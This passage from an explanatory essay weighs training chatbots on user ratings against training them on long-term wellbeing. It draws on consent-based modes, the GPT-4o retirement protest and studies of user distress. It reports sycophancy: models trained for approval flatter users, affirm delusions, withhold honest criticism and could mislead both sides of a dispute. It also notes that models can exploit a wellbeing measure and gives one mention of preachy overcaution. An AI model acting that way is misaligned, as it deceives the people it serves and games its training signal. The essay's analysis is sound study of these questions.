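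*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well they reason. An economist can ask which preferences would fit with the rest of what someone believes and values without supposing that those preferences already exist inside them. This helps if a person's attitudes mostly favor one option, but the would-be baker could reach consistency either by giving up the bakery or by caring less about security.

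A developer could also help users reflect instead of predicting what they would prefer after reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through reflection, on the view that people often form their preferences this way. But a model that chooses which trade-offs to raise may influence what the user comes to prefer, which again raises the problem of chatbots changing what satisfies people.

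### The argument for a wellbeing target

The case for training a model on users' wellbeing, even when users would rate another response higher, rests on four premises:

1. Ratings sometimes favour responses that leave users worse off.
2. Developers can identify at least some of these cases.
3. Developers can train models to respond better in them.
4. Developers have the standing to do so, meaning the right to make that decision for users.

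People usually choose what they expect to make them happier, which is a reason to doubt that training on ratings steers models away from users' wellbeing. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, the better-liked versions also left people's emotional health no worse. But averages can hide problems with particular kinds of request. Anderson and colleagues limit their argument to personal guidance and accept immediate preferences as a reasonable target for coding or summarising. The experiments with sycophantic chatbots support their argument, since people rated those chatbots higher but became less willing to apologise or less satisfied with their social lives. These experiments show that the problem can occur, but they don't measure how common it is.

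Disagreement among theories of wellbeing makes these cases harder to identify. If nothing settles what the would-be baker wants on reflection, a rating can't be wrong about it. The best reply is that a developer doesn't need a complete theory. A false claim about a television, a booking that was never made and encouragement to gamble are bad for nearly everyone on any of the three theories, and most users would object once they found out. This reply supports training a model not to deceive the novelist, but not steering the would-be baker towards security.

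Even a developer who can recognise bad advice may fail to correct it, because models can learn to exploit a wellbeing measure as easily as a rating. Other critics think that better instructions and interfaces would be enough without changing training. Anderson and colleagues reply that instructions will keep conflicting with a model's training for approval. They may underestimate instructions, since a single instruction greatly reduced how often models affirmed simulated users' delusions. Developers can clearly change what models do in conversations, but they have much less evidence that these changes improve users' lives.

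Even if a company could measure wellbeing perfectly, people would still dispute whether it has the standing to override users' choices for their own good. This is paternalism, and a company is badly placed to practise it. A friend who refuses to praise someone's novel knows the novelist and will hear about it if they are wrong, whereas a company sets one policy for hundreds of millions of people with different religions, families and ambitions, and may profit from the result.

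A model trained on ratings also influences people, in whatever direction raters happen to like, so defenders of a wellbeing target can argue that no neutral option exists. They are right, but it follows only that the company has to choose some policy. A canteen manager has to put the food in some order, but that doesn't entitle them to take away a customer's cake. The user's consent would be a better basis for overriding a momentary preference.

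### Consent, roles and relationships

Anderson and colleagues' proposal relies on consent. Companies would offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing, alongside the ordinary chatbot. Users would choose one of three roles: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that helps them think the problem through, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. The would-be baker might get a list of names from the concierge, a draft budget from the collaborator, and a question about six months without income from the coach.

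The model would have to explain any pushback briefly, citing the user's goals or the evidence. The user could overrule the model, change the goal or switch roles. Over longer periods, the model would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and offer a different mode. Companies would have to disclose what each mode was optimised for.

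This arrangement is close to deference, because a user who picks the coach has asked for disagreement. That avoids most of the objection about standing, but the arrangement may miss the people who most need it. Someone who wants to hear that they are a prophet is unlikely to choose a coach, and someone who does choose one can overrule it later that night. Making the coach the default would reach more of these people, but with less consent. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even in an opt-in system, and they want companies to audit these choices too.

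In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train assistants to meet standards for good assistance rather than to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The assistant would still learn what each user wants, but the standards would determine how it helps. Professions work in a similar way. An accountant who sees that a business plan leaves out the rent should say so, even if the client won't enjoy hearing it, and doesn't need a theory of the client's happiness to know this.

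Role-based standards work better for the case of the missing rent than for the novelist's. People broadly agree on what accountants owe their clients, but a general-purpose chatbot can act as an editor, a friend and a search engine in the same hour, and people expect different degrees of frankness from each. Someone also has to write the standards, and when a company does so alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely have, this raises the question of standing again.

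*Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines socioaffective alignment by how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological setting it creates with the user, where the interaction itself can change the user's preferences. The paper discusses tensions between a person's immediate and long-term interests, between being influenced and remaining autonomous, and between AI companionship and human relationships. Studying the relationship as it develops would reveal problems that checking single responses would miss, such as a user gradually ceasing to call their friends. The approach doesn't specify which side should take priority when the user prefers the chatbot, so resolving that conflict requires one of the other positions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls the balance between short-term wishes and long-term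 wellbeing one of the most important open questions in designing assistants.

Defenders of deference think users should decide, because a user usually knows more about their own life than the model does, has to live with the result, and can ask for criticism whenever they want it. Infante and colleagues' criticism of purification also supports policies that make it easier for people to choose, rather than policies that satisfy preferences an expert has reconstructed. Supporters of ordinary preference training, as Anderson and colleagues describe them, also warn that a wellbeing objective could make assistants intrusive and moralising. OpenAI (2026) has promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and to build a version of ChatGPT for adults on "the principle of treating adults like adults".

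The case for deferring to a user's preference is strongest when the user knows what they are getting. It is much weaker when the chatbot's flattery has produced the preference, or when the user would object to the reason behind the response. The novelist asked for an opinion on his chapters, and a model trained to please him did not give him an honest one. Telling him the truth would respect his request and probably serve his wellbeing too, but it would get a lower rating.

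### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o shows how hard it is to infer wellbeing from a strong preference. The company removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. It retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026. By then, 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. Free users could no longer select it, so that percentage understates demand among those who could.

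Two studies examined posts under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made during the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks; 6% did both. One user wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression". Another described losing it as a partner in a creative business.

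Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, used a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
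| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Many users objected to losing the choice as well as the model. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. One user compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who pulls the plate away and claims to know what the child wants. Anderson and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue for wellbeing, since a good parent doesn't agree to every request for candy. Their other examples, a therapist and a mentor, fit adult users better, because an adult can choose or leave a therapist.

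OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because most people had moved to newer models and it had improved those models in response to feedback from GPT-4o's users, so the retirement was not a clear case of paternalism. A better example is from September 2025, when ChatGPT began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users complained about being moved away from the model they preferred for emotional conversations. The policy may have protected people in danger, but it did not give users the power to overrule the system, which Anderson and colleagues consider essential.

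The protesters' distress at losing GPT-4o does not by itself show whether the model had been good for them. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes grief at losing a source of support, but also reactions that resemble withdrawal from an addiction. People suffer when they lose something good for them, such as a friend, and also when they give up something harmful, such as cigarettes.

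Do and colleagues measured distress in more than 7 million Reddit posts and comments from before and after 19 changes to chatbots that people used for companionship. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, suicidal thoughts by 11% and stress by 6%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a change, about 1.1% would afterwards. The increase in stress then shrank at a rate that would have erased it in about two weeks. These figures measure what people wrote, not their clinical condition. The researchers chose many of the changes partly because users had complained about them, so ordinary updates probably cause less distress.

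Fading distress also can't show whether a chatbot companion was good for the user, because grief and withdrawal both fade. Researchers would need to know how people's lives went afterwards. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness. This fits the view that the chatbots had been replacing something better, but the participants had volunteered for a short break and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Someone with few friends who permanently loses a companion may have nothing to replace it with.

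Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the protesters' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems five times with each of three models and had an automated judge score the responses. GPT-4o scored 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini scored 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) but worse at avoiding advice that professionals should give (9.28 compared with 9.70). In one conversation with a minor who was harming themselves, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages.

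These results suggest that the model people loved was less safe for some of them, but they don't prove that the protesters imagined the difference in warmth. The median empathy score was 9 for all three models, which made them hard to tell apart, and the test used a small model and short scripts instead of months of shared history.

Attachment to a model also doesn't seem to require GPT-4o's personality. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, the model's fans complained that the replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some GPT-4o campaigners have been unusually persistent. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) (roughly, "Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going") reports that one supporter proposed in October that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights so that people could run it without the company.

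Each reading is probably right about some people. OpenAI could have learned more by retiring the model for a randomly chosen group a few months before everyone else and surveying both groups. Even if most heavy users were better off without the model, how a company withdraws it would still matter. Do and colleagues found that expressions of loneliness initially rose more when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

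### People outside the conversation

Neither a user's rating nor a user's wellbeing accounts for effects on other people. Suppose two brothers are dividing their late mother's belongings, and one asks a chatbot to help him argue for more than his fair share. If the chatbot succeeds, he might gain 2 units of wellbeing while his brother loses 3. He would give the response a thumbs-up, and he might still be better off a year later. A developer who replaced ratings with a perfect measure of the user's long-run wellbeing would therefore still reward the response.

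Following informed preferences doesn't solve this problem, because the first brother may know exactly what he is doing and endorse it on reflection. Gabriel makes this point about unethical preferences generally, and concludes that developers may need to limit what an AI system does even when it follows informed preferences.

The user's interests sometimes coincide with other people's. An apology may save a friendship that both people value, so a sycophantic reply that discourages the apology could hurt both friends. But a developer can't rely on this, because some people benefit from treating others badly.

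One response is to add up everyone's wellbeing, but a chatbot that did so might work against its user whenever other people stood to gain more. Adding up preferences has a similar weakness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a majority's wish to exclude others can lead to unjust outcomes. Anderson and colleagues would rather have the model serve the user within limits on harm to other people, and have developers check whether it weakens shared agreement on facts or challenges some groups of users more than others. Lawyers work under similar constraints, since they argue for their clients but may not lie to the court.

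These limits are difficult to apply because the model is usually given only one side of a dispute, but some cases can be judged from one side. The Reddit readers in Cheng and colleagues' data had only the poster's version of events and still concluded that the poster was in the wrong. A developer could also give a model the same dispute twice, told once by each brother. If the model assured each brother that he deserved the larger share, it would have misled at least one of them, and the developer could discover this without surveying anyone.
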